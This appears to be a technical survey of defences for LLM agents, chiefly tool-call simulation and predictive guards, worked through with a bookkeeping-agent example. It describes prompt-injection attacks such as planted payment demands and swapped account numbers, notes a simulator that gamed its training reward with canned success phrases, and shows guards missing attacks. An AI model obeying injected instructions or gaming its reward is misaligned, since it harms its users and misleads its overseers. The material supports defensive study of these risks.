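# Simulating tool calls and separating data from planning as defences for LLM agents

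## How tool-using agents are attacked, and where the two defences act

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools in a loop. A tool is an ordinary function that reads or changes something outside the model, such as a mailbox, a code repository or a bank account. Agents are useful largely because they can read other people's documents and act on them, but this also makes them dangerous. Someone who can get an agent to read their text, for instance by sending it an email, may be able to steer what it does next. Even without an attack, an agent can misread a document and act on the misreading.

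Researchers have proposed many defences. One simulates a tool call, before or instead of running it, to check its likely consequences. Another keeps outsiders' text away from the model that chooses the tool calls and gives that text to a second model that has no tools. These two defences act at different points in the agent's loop.

### The loop and its single context

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, divides the agent loop into six steps. The agent receives a system prompt from its developer and a request from its user. It may fetch background documents from a database, and it may reason in writing about what to do next. Then it writes a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with given arguments, such as `send_payment(recipient, amount)`. The software around the model runs the function and adds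 the output to the model's context, which is the text the model takes in before each step. The loop repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of another tool call.

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, a benchmark of attacks on an agent with real email, chat and wallet accounts, put the loop into symbols, and the symbols bring out the weak point. At step $t$ the context has four parts,

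$$C_t = (C_{\text{sys-dev}},\ C_{\text{user}},\ C_{\text{agent},t},\ C_{\text{env},t}),$$

namely the developer's rules, the user's request, the agent's own earlier messages and calls, and everything that has come in from the environment. A function $\Gamma$ flattens all of it into one sequence of tokens, $x_t = \Gamma(C_t)$, and the model turns that sequence into the next action, $u_t = \Pi(x_t)$: a reply or a tool call. Only the developer and the user have any authority to give orders. But the model receives $x_t$, not $C_t$. Developers do put separators and role labels around tool outputs; these are more text in the same sequence, and as Wang and colleagues point out, words in an email can imitate words from the user.

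The role label on text in an agent's context seems to affect how often attacks succeed. In OpenClaw, the agent software that Zhao and colleagues tested, messages from members of a group chat had the same role label as the user's own requests, and all 15 group-chat attacks succeeded against all five models. Email text was labelled separately, as tool output, and email attacks succeeded in 2% to 20% of cases, depending on the model. The attacks were also worded differently in the two channels, so the label may not explain the whole gap.

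### A bookkeeping agent

Suppose a small company runs a bookkeeping agent with four tools: `read_email`, `read_file`, `send_payment` and `post_message`. Its user writes: pay the invoices that suppliers emailed this week, and post a summary to the finance channel. Two invoices have come in, one from a printer for €1,240 and one from a caterer for €380. A run without trouble goes like this:

1. `read_email` returns the week's messages, two of which have an invoice attached.
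2. `read_file` opens each invoice and returns its text, with an amount and an account number.
3. `send_payment` pays €1,240 to the printer's account, and a further call pays €380 to the caterer's.
4. `post_message` tells the finance channel what the agent has paid.

The control flow of a run is which tools the agent calls and in what order. The data flow is the values that pass from one tool's output into another tool's arguments. For instance, the printer's account number passes from the output of `read_file` into the `recipient` argument of `send_payment`. The user's request determines the general shape of the run (read, pay, report) but not the number of payments, their recipients, or their amounts. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that adapts its attacks to the agent under test, calls such a task param-open, meaning that the user names the action and leaves its parameters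 to the content the agent reads. People delegate to each other this way too, because delegating would save little work if they had to supply every detail themselves.

### What the attacker can do

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that a third party plants in data the agent reads while doing its user's task. The user is innocent and usually unaware of it, whereas in a direct injection the user is the attacker. The data that carries the instruction is untrusted, meaning that someone other than the user or the developer could have written it. For the bookkeeping agent, that includes every email and attachment, even those from honest suppliers, because the text alone doesn't show who wrote it.

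Ma and colleagues state the usual assumptions. They trust the user, the model, the software that runs the tool calls and any defence the operator has installed, but not what the tools return. The attacker can write to at least one place that the agent will read, try repeatedly, see when an attempt succeeds, and use another language model to draft the attempts. The attacker has no access to the model's internals and does not know the user's exact request or which defence is running. It is realistic to assume that attackers can see when they succeed, because someone who injects a request for money can count the payments that arrive.

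Other studies make different assumptions about what the attacker can do, and their success rates vary accordingly. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows the attacker to add text but not to edit or delete existing text. The public competition reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave attackers more help. They saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew the exact tool call to aim for. The paper acknowledges that a real attacker would have to discover this information first, and it treats its results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Still, none of these attacks requires breaking into a system. In the bookkeeping case, the attacker only has to email the address that receives the invoices.

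### Three ways the payments go wrong

Suppose an email that looks like a supplier's covering note contains an instruction for the assistant to pay an overdue balance of €4,800 to a given account before processing this week's invoices. The agent sends the €4,800, then pays the printer and the caterer and posts its summary. The control flow now includes a payment that the user's request did not call for. Taking away the agent's dangerous tools would not have helped, because it needs `send_payment` to pay the invoices.

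The user may well not notice an attack, because the agent still completes their task. *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark of indirect injection, found that GPT-5 often treated injected instructions as preliminary steps and carried them out along with the user's task, which it completed in 94.3% of attacked runs. Dziemian and colleagues built their competition around the danger of unnoticed attacks. In most of their scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and left no sign of it in its final reply.

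A subtler attacker keeps the number of payments the same but writes in the message that the printer has changed banks and gives a new account number. The agent then pays €1,240 to that account. It calls the same tools in the same order as in the clean run, and the only argument that differs is the account number, so the attack affects only the data flow. Gong and colleagues call such attacks near-target, because the outcome resembles a legitimate one. In one of their banking cases, the user wants a recurring payment of 50.0, and the injection raises it to 51.0 or moves it by a day.

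An attacker may not need to give the agent an instruction. A forged invoice with the wrong account number would be enough, and might fool a human clerk too. This is a problem for any defence that works by stopping the agent from obeying strangers, because here the agent obeys only its user. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) noted early that even an agent that isolates its tools remains vulnerable to an injection that only alters a tool's result, such as text in a hotel listing that leads the agent to recommend that hotel to a user who asked for one.

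An agent can also lose money by mistake, without any attack. Suppose the printer sends an invoice on Monday and a reminder on Thursday with the same file attached, and the agent pays both. Nobody planted anything and every value is genuine, but the company has overpaid by €1,240 and has to ask for it back. In *INFUSE*, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 75.0% of its tasks when no attack was present, as judged by a language model. Most of the failures may be harmless, such as a missing answer, but an agent with a payment tool can make more expensive mistakes.

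### Where simulation and separation act

One turn of the loop, with the two defences marked, looks like this:

> tool output → **separation** → planner → proposed tool call → **simulation** → tool runs → new tool output

Zhao and colleagues place a gate $\mathcal{P}$ between the model's proposal and its execution. For each proposed call, the gate returns a decision, $d_t = \mathcal{P}(C_t, u_t)$, to allow the call, hold it for human review or block it. Simulation belongs at this gate. A simulator is a language model that predicts what a tool call would return or change, without running it. A predictive guard allows or blocks a call according to its predicted consequences. Given the agent's second payment to the printer, a good simulator would predict a ledger with two payments against one invoice number, and the guard could then stop the payment before any money moved.

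A gate can also work without predictions. The one in *LivePI* applies fixed rules, seven of them written for the test environment, and is paired with a filter on incoming text. No attack got through when the model was GPT-5.3-Codex. On a separate set of ordinary tasks, the gate held 8 of 899 tool calls for review and blocked one. Zhao and colleagues tailored the rules to the attacks in their own benchmark and claim no general protection, so this result is mainly evidence that intervening just before a tool call runs is workable.

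By that moment, the model has already read the email. Separation acts earlier, between a tool's output and the planner, the model that chooses tool calls. Under this defence, the planner never reads untrusted data. A proxy model without tools reads the supplier's email instead and extracts the amount and the account number. In the symbols above, separation removes outsiders' text from $C_{\text{env},t}$ before $\Gamma$ builds the planner's input. The demand for an extra €4,800 then reaches only a model that cannot pay anyone. However, the account number still has to get from the invoice to `send_payment`, and a forged number can get there the same way.

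### How AgentDojo measures attacks

Much of the evidence on both defences comes from the AgentDojo benchmark (Debenedetti et al., 2024) or extensions of it. AgentDojo consists of four simulated workplaces, each with a state (an inbox, a calendar, a bank account) and a set of tools that read and write that state. The tools are ordinary code rather than simulated by a language model, which injected text might also fool. A user task consists of an instruction and a function that checks whether the agent carried it out, using the agent's answer and the state before and after the run. An injection task consists of an attacker's goal and a check of the same kind. Within each workplace, the benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task, and each pair is one security test case.

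| Workplace | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team chat, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| All | | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The benchmark has since grown to over 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026).

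In one banking task, similar to the bookkeeping example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file. This task can be paired with the goal of sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Every user task comes with a correct sequence of tool calls, which the benchmark uses to find the data the agent will have to read. It then writes the attack into a placeholder in that data. The standard attack text poses as an important message from the user, asking the model to do the attacker's task before the original one. After the agent runs, the two check functions inspect what has happened to the account.

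Researchers use these checks to calculate two measures. The attack success rate is the share of attacked test cases in which the attacker's goal is carried out. Utility is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes, measured both with and without attacks. AgentDojo's version under attack also requires that the run have no adversarial side effects. Neither number means much alone. An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, and an incompetent agent can score close to zero. In the 2024 tests, under 1% of attacks succeeded against the model Command R+, but it completed only about a quarter of its tasks without attacks.

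AgentDojo may flatter some defences. In a large number of its cases the user's task only needs to read things while the attack needs to write, so an agent that picks its tools before seeing any data already escapes a good deal. The user's task calls for tools that would suffice for the attack in just 17% of cases, and the bookkeeping agent belongs with those. The attack texts that ship with the benchmark are also fixed. Ma and colleagues found that PIGuard, a classifier that flags injected text, stopped all of the fixed attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent and then let 28.0% through once the attacks could adapt. (They also cite AgentDyn, a 2026 successor with more open-ended tasks, as evidence that closed tasks make attacks look weaker than they are.)

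Current models resist familiar attacks well and subtler ones less well. Anthropic reports, in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Gong and colleagues tested seven models on AgentDojo, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with no added defence at run time and three attempts per case for attackers. Attacks pursuing the benchmark's own goals had success rates of 1.5% to 5.9%. Near-target attacks, which aim for a small error inside the expected action, had success rates from 7.5% for Opus 5 to 32.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two ranges use different checks, since a near-target attack succeeds as soon as the agent issues the altered call, whereas AgentDojo's own goals require a change in the state of the environment. For near-target changes that met a stricter test of harm, the rates were 2.8% to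 12.8%.

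## Using a language model to simulate tool calls

A language model that has seen enough documentation and program output can make a fair guess at what a tool will return. If the bookkeeping agent makes a call to pay the printer €1,240, the model might write a confirmation with a date, a reference number and a new balance, but no money moves because the model has only produced text.

Developers can use that text in several ways. They can test an agent on simulated tools before giving it real ones. They can predict the effects of each call while the agent works and block the calls that look harmful. They can also answer a suspicious call with an invented result, so that the agent carries on as if the call had gone through. All of these are called simulation, but testing does not protect an agent that is already in use.

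### Testing an agent on simulated tools

Letting an untested bookkeeping agent loose on a real bank account would be reckless. AgentDojo gets round this with a fake bank written in ordinary code, but someone has to program every new tool. With a simulator, the tester only has to describe the tools. A test might go like this:

1. The tester writes down each tool's name, arguments and expected output, the user's request, and a starting state, such as two invoices in the inbox and €9,000 in the account.
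2. The agent calls `read_email`.
3. The simulator receives the tool descriptions, the starting state, the history so far and the new call. It writes the emails that the call might return.
4. The agent takes in those emails as though they were real and makes its next call. The simulator answers that one too, and so on until the agent finishes.
5. Another language model grades the transcript, once for harm and once for whether the agent did what the user wanted.

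*Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented ToolEmu, an early benchmark of this type. Its 144 test cases cover mistakes rather than attacks, such as an instruction that leaves something out or an agent that misunderstands it. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) later used ToolEmu to test a defence, with GPT-4o both simulating the tools and grading the transcripts. Without the defence, an agent running on GPT-4o scored 0.42 for safety and 0.25 for utility, while one running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63 and 0.54. Both models date from 2024, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

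Is a language model a fair grader? Human graders from the *SafeMCP* team went through the 144 cases themselves and agreed with GPT-4o about safety in 97.92% of them, which is all but three. This is less impressive than it looks. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect from graders who hand out the same labels at random. The reported kappa for safety is 0.657, which implies a $p_e$ of about 0.94. Nearly all the cases must have had the same label. For utility, the graders agreed in 88.19% of cases, with a kappa of 0.553.

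A bigger problem, which even a perfect grader wouldn't solve, is that the simulated outputs may differ from those of the real tools. The humans couldn't check for this because they read the same invented outputs as GPT-4o. If the simulated bank asks for confirmation before any payment over €1,000 and the company's actual bank doesn't, the agent will look safer in the test than it is at work, and nobody could tell from the transcript alone.

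The word "sandbox" in ToolEmu's title can also mislead. In computer security, a sandbox runs a program under limits so that it can't affect anything outside them. ToolEmu simulates the tools instead of running them, so there are no real effects to contain. Once the developer connects the agent to a real bank, the test doesn't limit the payments the agent can make.

### Simulators built for the job

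Any capable language model can play a tool if the prompt asks for it, but researchers now also train models specially. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) presents two models that simulate seven kinds of environment: tool servers, web search, the command line, code repositories, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. At each turn the model computes

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = f_\theta(c,\ o_{\le t},\ a_{\le t}).$$

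Here $c$ is a system prompt that describes the environment and may give its starting state, $o_{\le t}$ is everything the environment has returned so far, $a_{\le t}$ is everything the agent has done, including the new call, and $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ is the predicted output. The formula doesn't include the real environment, so if the company paid the printer's invoice last week and neither $c$ nor the history mentions it, the model has no information about the payment. The Qwen Team call state the bottleneck because agents learn less from simulated practice when the simulator lacks a detailed starting state.

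The training drew on more than 10 million recorded interactions with real environments. The model first learned to continue such records, then learned from 7,094 examples with written reasoning about what should happen next. Finally, in reinforcement learning, another language model scored each predicted output on its format, facts, consistency, realism and quality, while small programs checked some outputs for correctness. During this stage, the simulator began inserting phrases like "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its outputs, which raised its scores without making its predictions more accurate. A simulator that does this would be unreliable for predicting whether a payment will go wrong. The team countered the problem with the program checks and a stricter scoring prompt.

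On the Qwen Team's own benchmark, the larger model scored 58.71 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.25. The team uses its simulators to train agents rather than to guard them. One advantage for training is that $c$ can specify failures that real test systems rarely produce when needed. In one example, the prompt describes a machine with only 2 GB of free disk space, where an installation must download normally and then fail while unpacking. A tester could similarly have `send_payment` time out after the money has left, to see whether the bookkeeping agent pays again.

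*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the simulator model its own tools. The system prompt opens with "You are the environment" and instructs the model to produce the errors and failures that the real environment would. The model can look up rules reconstructed from records of the real tools, check a structured state for the current session and try out a rule before committing to it. It then submits the state change and the exact output text. This should help keep long runs consistent, so that a payment made at the third step still shows in the balance at the tenth.

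### Forecasting a call before it runs

At run time the simulator works alongside real tools. The guard loop has two parts, a prediction and a gate:

$$r = W(\text{context},\ \text{action},\ \text{policies};\ h), \qquad b = G(r).$$

The simulator $W$ takes in what has happened so far, the proposed call and the operator's safety policies, and predicts the consequences over a horizon of $h$ steps. The gate $G$ turns the prediction $r$ into a decision $b$. If $G$ allows the call, the real tool runs and its output goes into the agent's context. If $G$ blocks the call, the agent can revise its proposal and the loop starts again. The prediction formula follows *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026).

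Predicting a call's effects can reveal harm that a guard would miss if it only checked whether the call looks dangerous. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is setting up a Python project and changes the computer's main Python version to get the code running. This looks like a harmless upgrade, but other services on the machine depend on the old version, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the system. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each step could be routine, but together they leak a confidential file.

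Both papers call guards that judge only the present action "reactive". The distinction between reactive and predictive guards isn't sharp, because a language model that judges whether a command is safe already relies on some prediction of what the command does. A predictive guard makes that prediction explicit and uses it to decide.

### Three predictive guards

SafePred protects agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Its simulator is a language model with a long prompt. The input includes the current screen as text, the proposed action, the user's task, the safety policies, the most recent steps and the agent's plan. The model predicts what the screen will show next and how the action will affect the rest of the task, for instance by creating an irreversible obstacle. It doesn't simulate the later steps one by one, because Chen and colleagues consider such rollouts unreliable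 when the environment may change or an attacker may interfere.

The same model then lists the policies that the action would violate. A fixed rule converts the list into a risk score $r(a)$, and the action goes ahead if $r(a) \le \tau$, where $\tau$ is a preset threshold. Otherwise the agent receives written guidance, revises its plan and tries again, up to a maximum number of attempts. In one case, the agent chose to give up after reading an on-screen instruction to stop work immediately. SafePred predicted that the screen would stay the same and the user's task would fail. It gave the action a risk score of 0.8 and advised the agent to ignore the message and keep indenting lines of code.

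With the large model Qwen3-Max as the simulator, SafePred raised the share of tasks in which a GPT-4o agent complied with the policies from 87.0% to 99.0% on OS-Harm, a benchmark of desktop tasks. On WASP, which tests prompt injection on websites, compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. Task success also rose, from 22.0% to 35.0% on OS-Harm and from 63.1% to 97.6% on WASP, so the guidance seems to help the agent complete tasks as well as block actions.

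Prediction is supposed to be especially useful against long-term risks, but the evidence for this is limited. Chen and colleagues identified 44 OS-Harm tasks with such risks. The agent complied in 41 of them (93.2%) without a guard and in all 44 with SafePred. A generic safety prompt also achieved full compliance, although the agent then completed only one of the tasks. Over the whole benchmark, SafePred nearly doubled the number of tokens used and roughly tripled the latency. A smaller simulator, with 8 billion parameters, had less overhead but reached only 94.0% compliance on OS-Harm, slightly below the generic prompt's 95.0%. Its training data also included larger models' predictions on OS-Harm itself, which probably raised its score.

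SafeMCP runs on the server that supplies the agent's tools. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting agents to tools. For each call, a model with 8 billion parameters predicts the state that would follow and labels it safe, critical or unsafe. A state is critical if nothing has gone wrong yet but at least one tool could now cause a disaster. If the label is unsafe, the server blocks the call and returns an error. Otherwise the call runs, and the server's next list of tools for the agent omits any that the model predicts would lead to harm. For example, an agent that has just gained administrator access might lose the tool that switches off the firewall and have to find another way to finish the job.

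The model is first trained on simulated runs to predict the next state and any unsafe steps that come later. It is then trained on 2,000 worked examples, and finally with reinforcement learning that rewards the right label and the right list of tools to remove. On ToolEmu, SafeMCP raised the GPT-4o agent's safety score from 0.42 to 0.99, while utility fell from 0.25 to 0.22. On AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs harmful requests with benign ones, the agent's score fell from 0.51 to 0.17 on harmful requests and from 0.79 to 0.76 on benign ones.

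The ToolEmu result is somewhat circular. Wang and colleagues kept the test instructions out of SafeMCP's training data, but the training runs used tools from ToolEmu and AgentHarm. In the ToolEmu test, GPT-4o makes up the tool outputs, so a small model is predicting a larger model's inventions for tools it has trained on. The test on Agent-SafetyBench, a benchmark not used in training, is more informative, and average safety there rose from 31.2% to 77.6%.

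DreamGuard makes no forecast in words. A fixed language model converts each step into a list of 2,560 numbers, and a small recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the whole run, predicts what that summary would become after the proposed call. From the predicted summary it computes $p^{\text{haz}}$, the probability that the call itself does harm, and $p^{\text{pre}}$, a measure of whether the run is drifting towards harm. Averages of $p^{\text{pre}}$ over past steps are combined with $p^{\text{haz}}$ into a single score $S$. The gate is then

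$$
b = \begin{cases} \text{block} & \text{if } p^{\text{haz}} \ge \lambda_{\text{block}}, \\ \text{hold} & \text{otherwise, if } S \ge \lambda_{\text{hold}}, \\ \text{pass} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
$$

DreamGuard is fast because it works with numbers. It takes about 25 milliseconds per call, compared with 7 to 19 seconds for SafePred in the same tests. But if it stops a payment, for example, it gives the operator only two risk scores, without explaining what might have gone wrong.

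Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard on SafetyDrift, a collection of runs in which risk builds up gradually. On runs held back from training, it flagged 96.3% of the unsafe ones and 3.7% of the safe ones. The test set was probably small, because these rates and those of every rival guard on the same test are multiples of 1/27. On AgentDojo, with the same thresholds, DreamGuard flagged 76.9% of unsafe runs and 29.4% of safe ones, while SafePred flagged 33.5% of unsafe runs and 5.1% of safe ones. SafePred's results here differ greatly from those in its own paper, but its designers built it for screens, and here a competing team ran it on tool calls.

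Lin and colleagues also ran a live test on 100 cases with a GPT-5.1 agent. Without a guard, the outcome was safe in 9 of the 48 dangerous cases. SafePred raised this to 20 and DreamGuard to 35. In the 52 harmless cases, the agent succeeded 49 times without a guard, 35 times with SafePred and 47 times with DreamGuard.

| | SafePred | SafeMCP | DreamGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | The next screen and the effect on the task, in words | The next state, in words, with a safety label | A numerical summary of the run, with two risk scores |
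| How the model learns | Large models need only a prompt; the small one copies their predictions | Simulated runs, worked examples, reinforcement learning | Recorded runs from SafetyDrift |
| What follows a bad forecast | The agent gets guidance and tries again | The server blocks the call or removes tools | The guard holds or blocks the call |

### Answering a call with an invented result

When a defence blocks a tool call, it still has to return something to the agent. SafeMCP returns an error and SafePred returns guidance. A defence could also return a made-up result. Suppose the bookkeeping agent has fallen for the email about an overdue balance and calls `send_payment` for €4,800. The defence doesn't run the call, but returns a realistic confirmation. The agent then goes back to its invoices because the payment appears to have gone through, whereas an error message might have led it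 to look for another way to pay.

The defence has to know which calls to simulate. It can compare them with a plan that the agent made before it read any outside data. *IPIGuard* (2025) has the agent draw up such a plan as a graph. Each node is a tool call with its arguments, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second call needs the first one's output. Some arguments may depend on outputs that don't exist yet, such as the printer's account number before `read_file` has run. After planning, IPIGuard restricts any new calls that outside data introduces. If a €4,800 payment appeared nowhere in the graph, a defence with such a plan could detect it and send back a fake receipt.

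Invented results also make the agent's record false. The summary for the finance channel would list a €4,800 payment that never happened. If the suspicion was mistaken, the harm is worse, because the printer goes unpaid while the user reads that everything is settled. The software would have to keep its own log of which results were fake and correct the final report before anyone relied on it.

### The bookkeeping payments under a predictive guard

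Suppose the company gives its guard two policies: pay only invoices that suppliers emailed this week, and pay each invoice once. The second policy should prevent the duplicate payment to the printer, because the context contains the first payment and both copies of the invoice. The guard blocks the call and explains why, and the agent moves on to the caterer's invoice.

The simulator could plausibly catch the €4,800 demand too, because it can predict a payment with no matching invoice, which the first policy forbids. But the attacker's email is also part of the simulator's context. If the attacker claims in it that the balance comes from an invoice sent on Tuesday and since archived, the simulator may predict an invoice that doesn't exist. Chen and colleagues report that SafePred fails mainly when it treats an attacker's text as a generic warning and doesn't separate it from harmless content.

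The changed account number is even harder to catch. The agent proposes to pay €1,240 to the account number in the attacker's message. The simulator predicts that the payment will go through, that the balance will fall by €1,240 and that the printer's invoice will count as paid. This satisfies both policies, so the guard allows the call. Most of the prediction is correct, but it misses who owns the account, which nothing in the context reveals. The company could add its list of known supplier accounts to the context, but then a line of ordinary code could compare the two numbers more reliably than a language model.

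### What a pass is worth

A pass means that a model did not foresee harm. How much this should reassure anyone depends on how often the model misses harm and how often it raises false alarms. DreamGuard's AgentDojo figures give a rough idea. It missed 23.1% of unsafe runs and passed 70.6% of safe ones, so a pass multiplies the odds that a run is unsafe by

$$\frac{0.231}{0.706} \approx 0.33.$$

If 1% of the bookkeeping agent's runs were unsafe and these rates carried over, about 0.33% of the runs that passed would still be unsafe. That's a real improvement, but the guard would also raise many false alarms. In a thousand runs, it would flag about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and about 290 of the safe ones.

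The *SafeMCP* paper contains a theorem that might seem to promise more. It defines the ideal set of calls in a state $s$ as those with no chance of leading to an unsafe state,

$$\Phi^*(s) = \{a : P(s' \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \mid s, a) = 0\},$$

and argues that outside the unsafe states this set is never empty, so that the agent always has a safe move. The proof has a gap when tools behave unpredictably. Its definition counts a state as unsafe if disaster has already struck or if every available call is certain to lead to an unsafe state. A state where every call carries a 1% risk is neither, and yet it offers no call with zero risk. Even where the theorem holds, it is about the true probabilities $P$, and SafeMCP has only a learned guess at them. Wang and colleagues show a case in which its forecast overlooked that a search for a guest had given an ambiguous result. The agent was about to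 email someone's access history to the wrong person when a second check, on the email itself, blocked it.

Lin and colleagues set DreamGuard's thresholds on safe runs so that only a chosen share of similar safe runs should trigger an alarm. There is no corresponding limit on the share of harmful calls that pass. The limit on false alarms also depends on new runs resembling those used to set the thresholds, which may be why the false-alarm rate rose from 3.7% on SafetyDrift to 29.4% on AgentDojo.

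An attacker who can keep trying will look for cases the model misses, so miss rates measured on fixed attacks are likely to be too low. An operator can't solve this just by giving the forecasts more influence, since *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* found that doing so did not steadily improve safety. If the guard mistakenly allows a `send_payment` call, the real tool runs, and the money is as hard to recover as it would have been without a guard.

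## Where simulated results differ from real ones

A predictive guard may let a harmful call through because it misjudges a correct forecast or because the forecast itself is wrong. Forecast errors are fairly easy to measure, since a researcher can run the real tool somewhere safe and compare its output with the forecast. Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues made this comparison in *False Prophets* (2026) for simulators of the command line, where an agent types commands and reads the text output.

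They give an example in which an agent tries to run a script that clears old build files out of a project. The script finds the project through a variable, a named setting that GitHub's build machines always provide. The simulator predicts that the script will delete only the old files, which would be correct on a build machine. But the agent is working on a developer's computer, where nobody has set the variable. The command line treats an unset variable as empty text, so the path loses its first part and points to a system folder with a similar name. The script then deletes basic programs that the computer needs. This can happen without an attacker, and nothing in the script shows which machine it will run on.

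### Seven hundred scripts and two simulators

The benchmark has 700 short scripts, 100 for each of seven suspected weaknesses. A free language model wrote them from brief descriptions, such as a Fibonacci program that should take a few minutes. Imgrund and colleagues deliberately made the scripts tricky, because an attacker only has to find one script that the simulator gets wrong. The scores are therefore closer to worst-case accuracy than to accuracy in ordinary use.

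They tested Code World Model (CWM) and the smaller of the two *Qwen-AgentWorld* models. Meta released CWM with the paper *CWM* (2025) and trained it partly on records of Python programs and command-line sessions. They gave both models the system prompt published for Qwen-AgentWorld because CWM has no official one for terminals, which may have put CWM at a disadvantage.

For each script, the simulators predicted the output and the exit code after 30 seconds. An exit code is a number that a program returns when it stops, with zero for success and any other number for failure. To get the true answers, the team ran every script in a container, an isolated environment with its own files, and stopped any script that exceeded 30 seconds or 512 MiB of memory. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched exactly, except that an empty output was also accepted for a script that timed out.

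| Weakness tested | Qwen-AgentWorld: exit code | Qwen-AgentWorld: output | CWM: exit code | CWM: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading code | 100% | 91% | 90% | 31% |
| Injected comments | 100% | 96% | 99% | 55% |
| Run time | 72% | 48% | 56% | 31% |
| Chance | 94% | 31% | 92% | 9% |
| Missing knowledge | 95% | 41% | 85% | 9% |
| Live external state | 87% | 5% | 93% | 11% |
| Long output | 87% | 25% | 26% | 16% |
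| All | 91% | 48% | 77% | 23% |

Qwen-AgentWorld predicted 91% of exit codes correctly, but 612 of the 700 scripts finished normally, so a program that always answered "success" would have scored 87%, well above CWM. The simulators' mistakes also lean towards predicting success. Qwen-AgentWorld got 97% of exit codes right for scripts that finished normally, 49% for the 75 that ran out of time or memory, and 31% for the 13 that ended in an error. CWM's figures were 88%, 1% and 8%. Thirteen scripts are too few for a precise estimate, but the overall pattern is worrying for a guard, which is meant to catch the calls that will go badly.

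The output scores are probably too harsh, because a predicted clock time that is one second off counts as a complete miss. This affects the paper's claim that attackers can cause mispredictions with up to 95% success, which seems to be based on Qwen-AgentWorld's 5% output accuracy on scripts that depend on live external state. Many wrong outputs of this kind would be harmless, and Imgrund and colleagues did not measure the damage that wrong predictions cause. They chose not to publish an attack on a complete agent and knew of no publicly available agent that relied on such a simulator.

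### Causes that a better model would not remove

They regard four of the causes as fundamental: run time, chance, unknown configuration and live external state.

A simulator can't always predict a script's run time. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. The theorem doesn't strictly apply when there is a 30-second limit, since anyone can find the answer by running the script for 30 seconds. But that is execution rather than simulation, and for some programs there is no quicker way to find out. How long a script takes also depends on the processor and on what else the machine is doing.

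One script in the benchmark computes a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the correct value, 65,533, possibly because it had memorised it, and CWM predicted 5. The real script was still running after an hour. When the team allowed an hour for scripts with heavy computation, both simulators underestimated the run time in 95% of cases. CWM predicted less than one second for 90% of the scripts, but 21% of the scripts didn't finish within the hour. An operator can put a time limit on the real command, but stopping a program halfway may leave the system in an unplanned state.

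A single predicted output also can't represent a program with several possible outcomes. In another script, three processes each write one letter to the same place at about the same time, and the order depends on how the operating system schedules them. The real run produced YXZ. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted XYZ, the order in which the letters appear in the script, which would have been right on some other run. Running the simulator several times may show that the outcome varies, but the predicted frequencies would be unreliable because language models are biased when they pick random values.

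The unset variable is a case of unknown configuration. So is a script that uses a new option of a common command for measuring file sizes. Both simulators recognised the option and predicted that the command would succeed, but the container had an older version that rejected the option. More training data would not have helped, because the simulators had no information about which version was installed.

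Live external state covers anything that can change outside the script. One script queries a network connection with a common name. Both simulators predicted that the connection was active, but the container had no connection with that name. The command still ended with exit code zero, so an agent that checked only the exit code would not have noticed the difference.

I would hesitate to call all four equally fundamental.

 

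Unknown configuration and live state are obstacles only while the simulator lacks the information. Imgrund and colleagues recommend giving it the operating system, the time and other details, or letting it look them up. More information also helped in *MIRAGE* (2026), which uses a language model to stand in for the services a program depends on, so that developers can test the program without them. The simulated replies were fully correct in 93% of cases when the model could read the service's source code, and in 18% when it couldn't.

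If a script needs a random number or today's date, the software around the agent can avoid a mismatch by fetching the value once and using it in both the simulation and the real run. This doesn't work for the three competing processes, because nobody can fix their order in advance.

### Causes that a better model could remove

Both simulators did badly on long outputs, even from very simple scripts. Given a script that prints "hello" a million times, Qwen-AgentWorld wrote it 18,380 times and never reached an exit code. Ordinary code can easily count to a million, so the failure comes from generating text one token at a time. Long outputs can also be expensive, because the operator pays for every token the simulator writes and pays again if the agent reads them. Capping the output length would limit the cost but wouldn't make the prediction correct.

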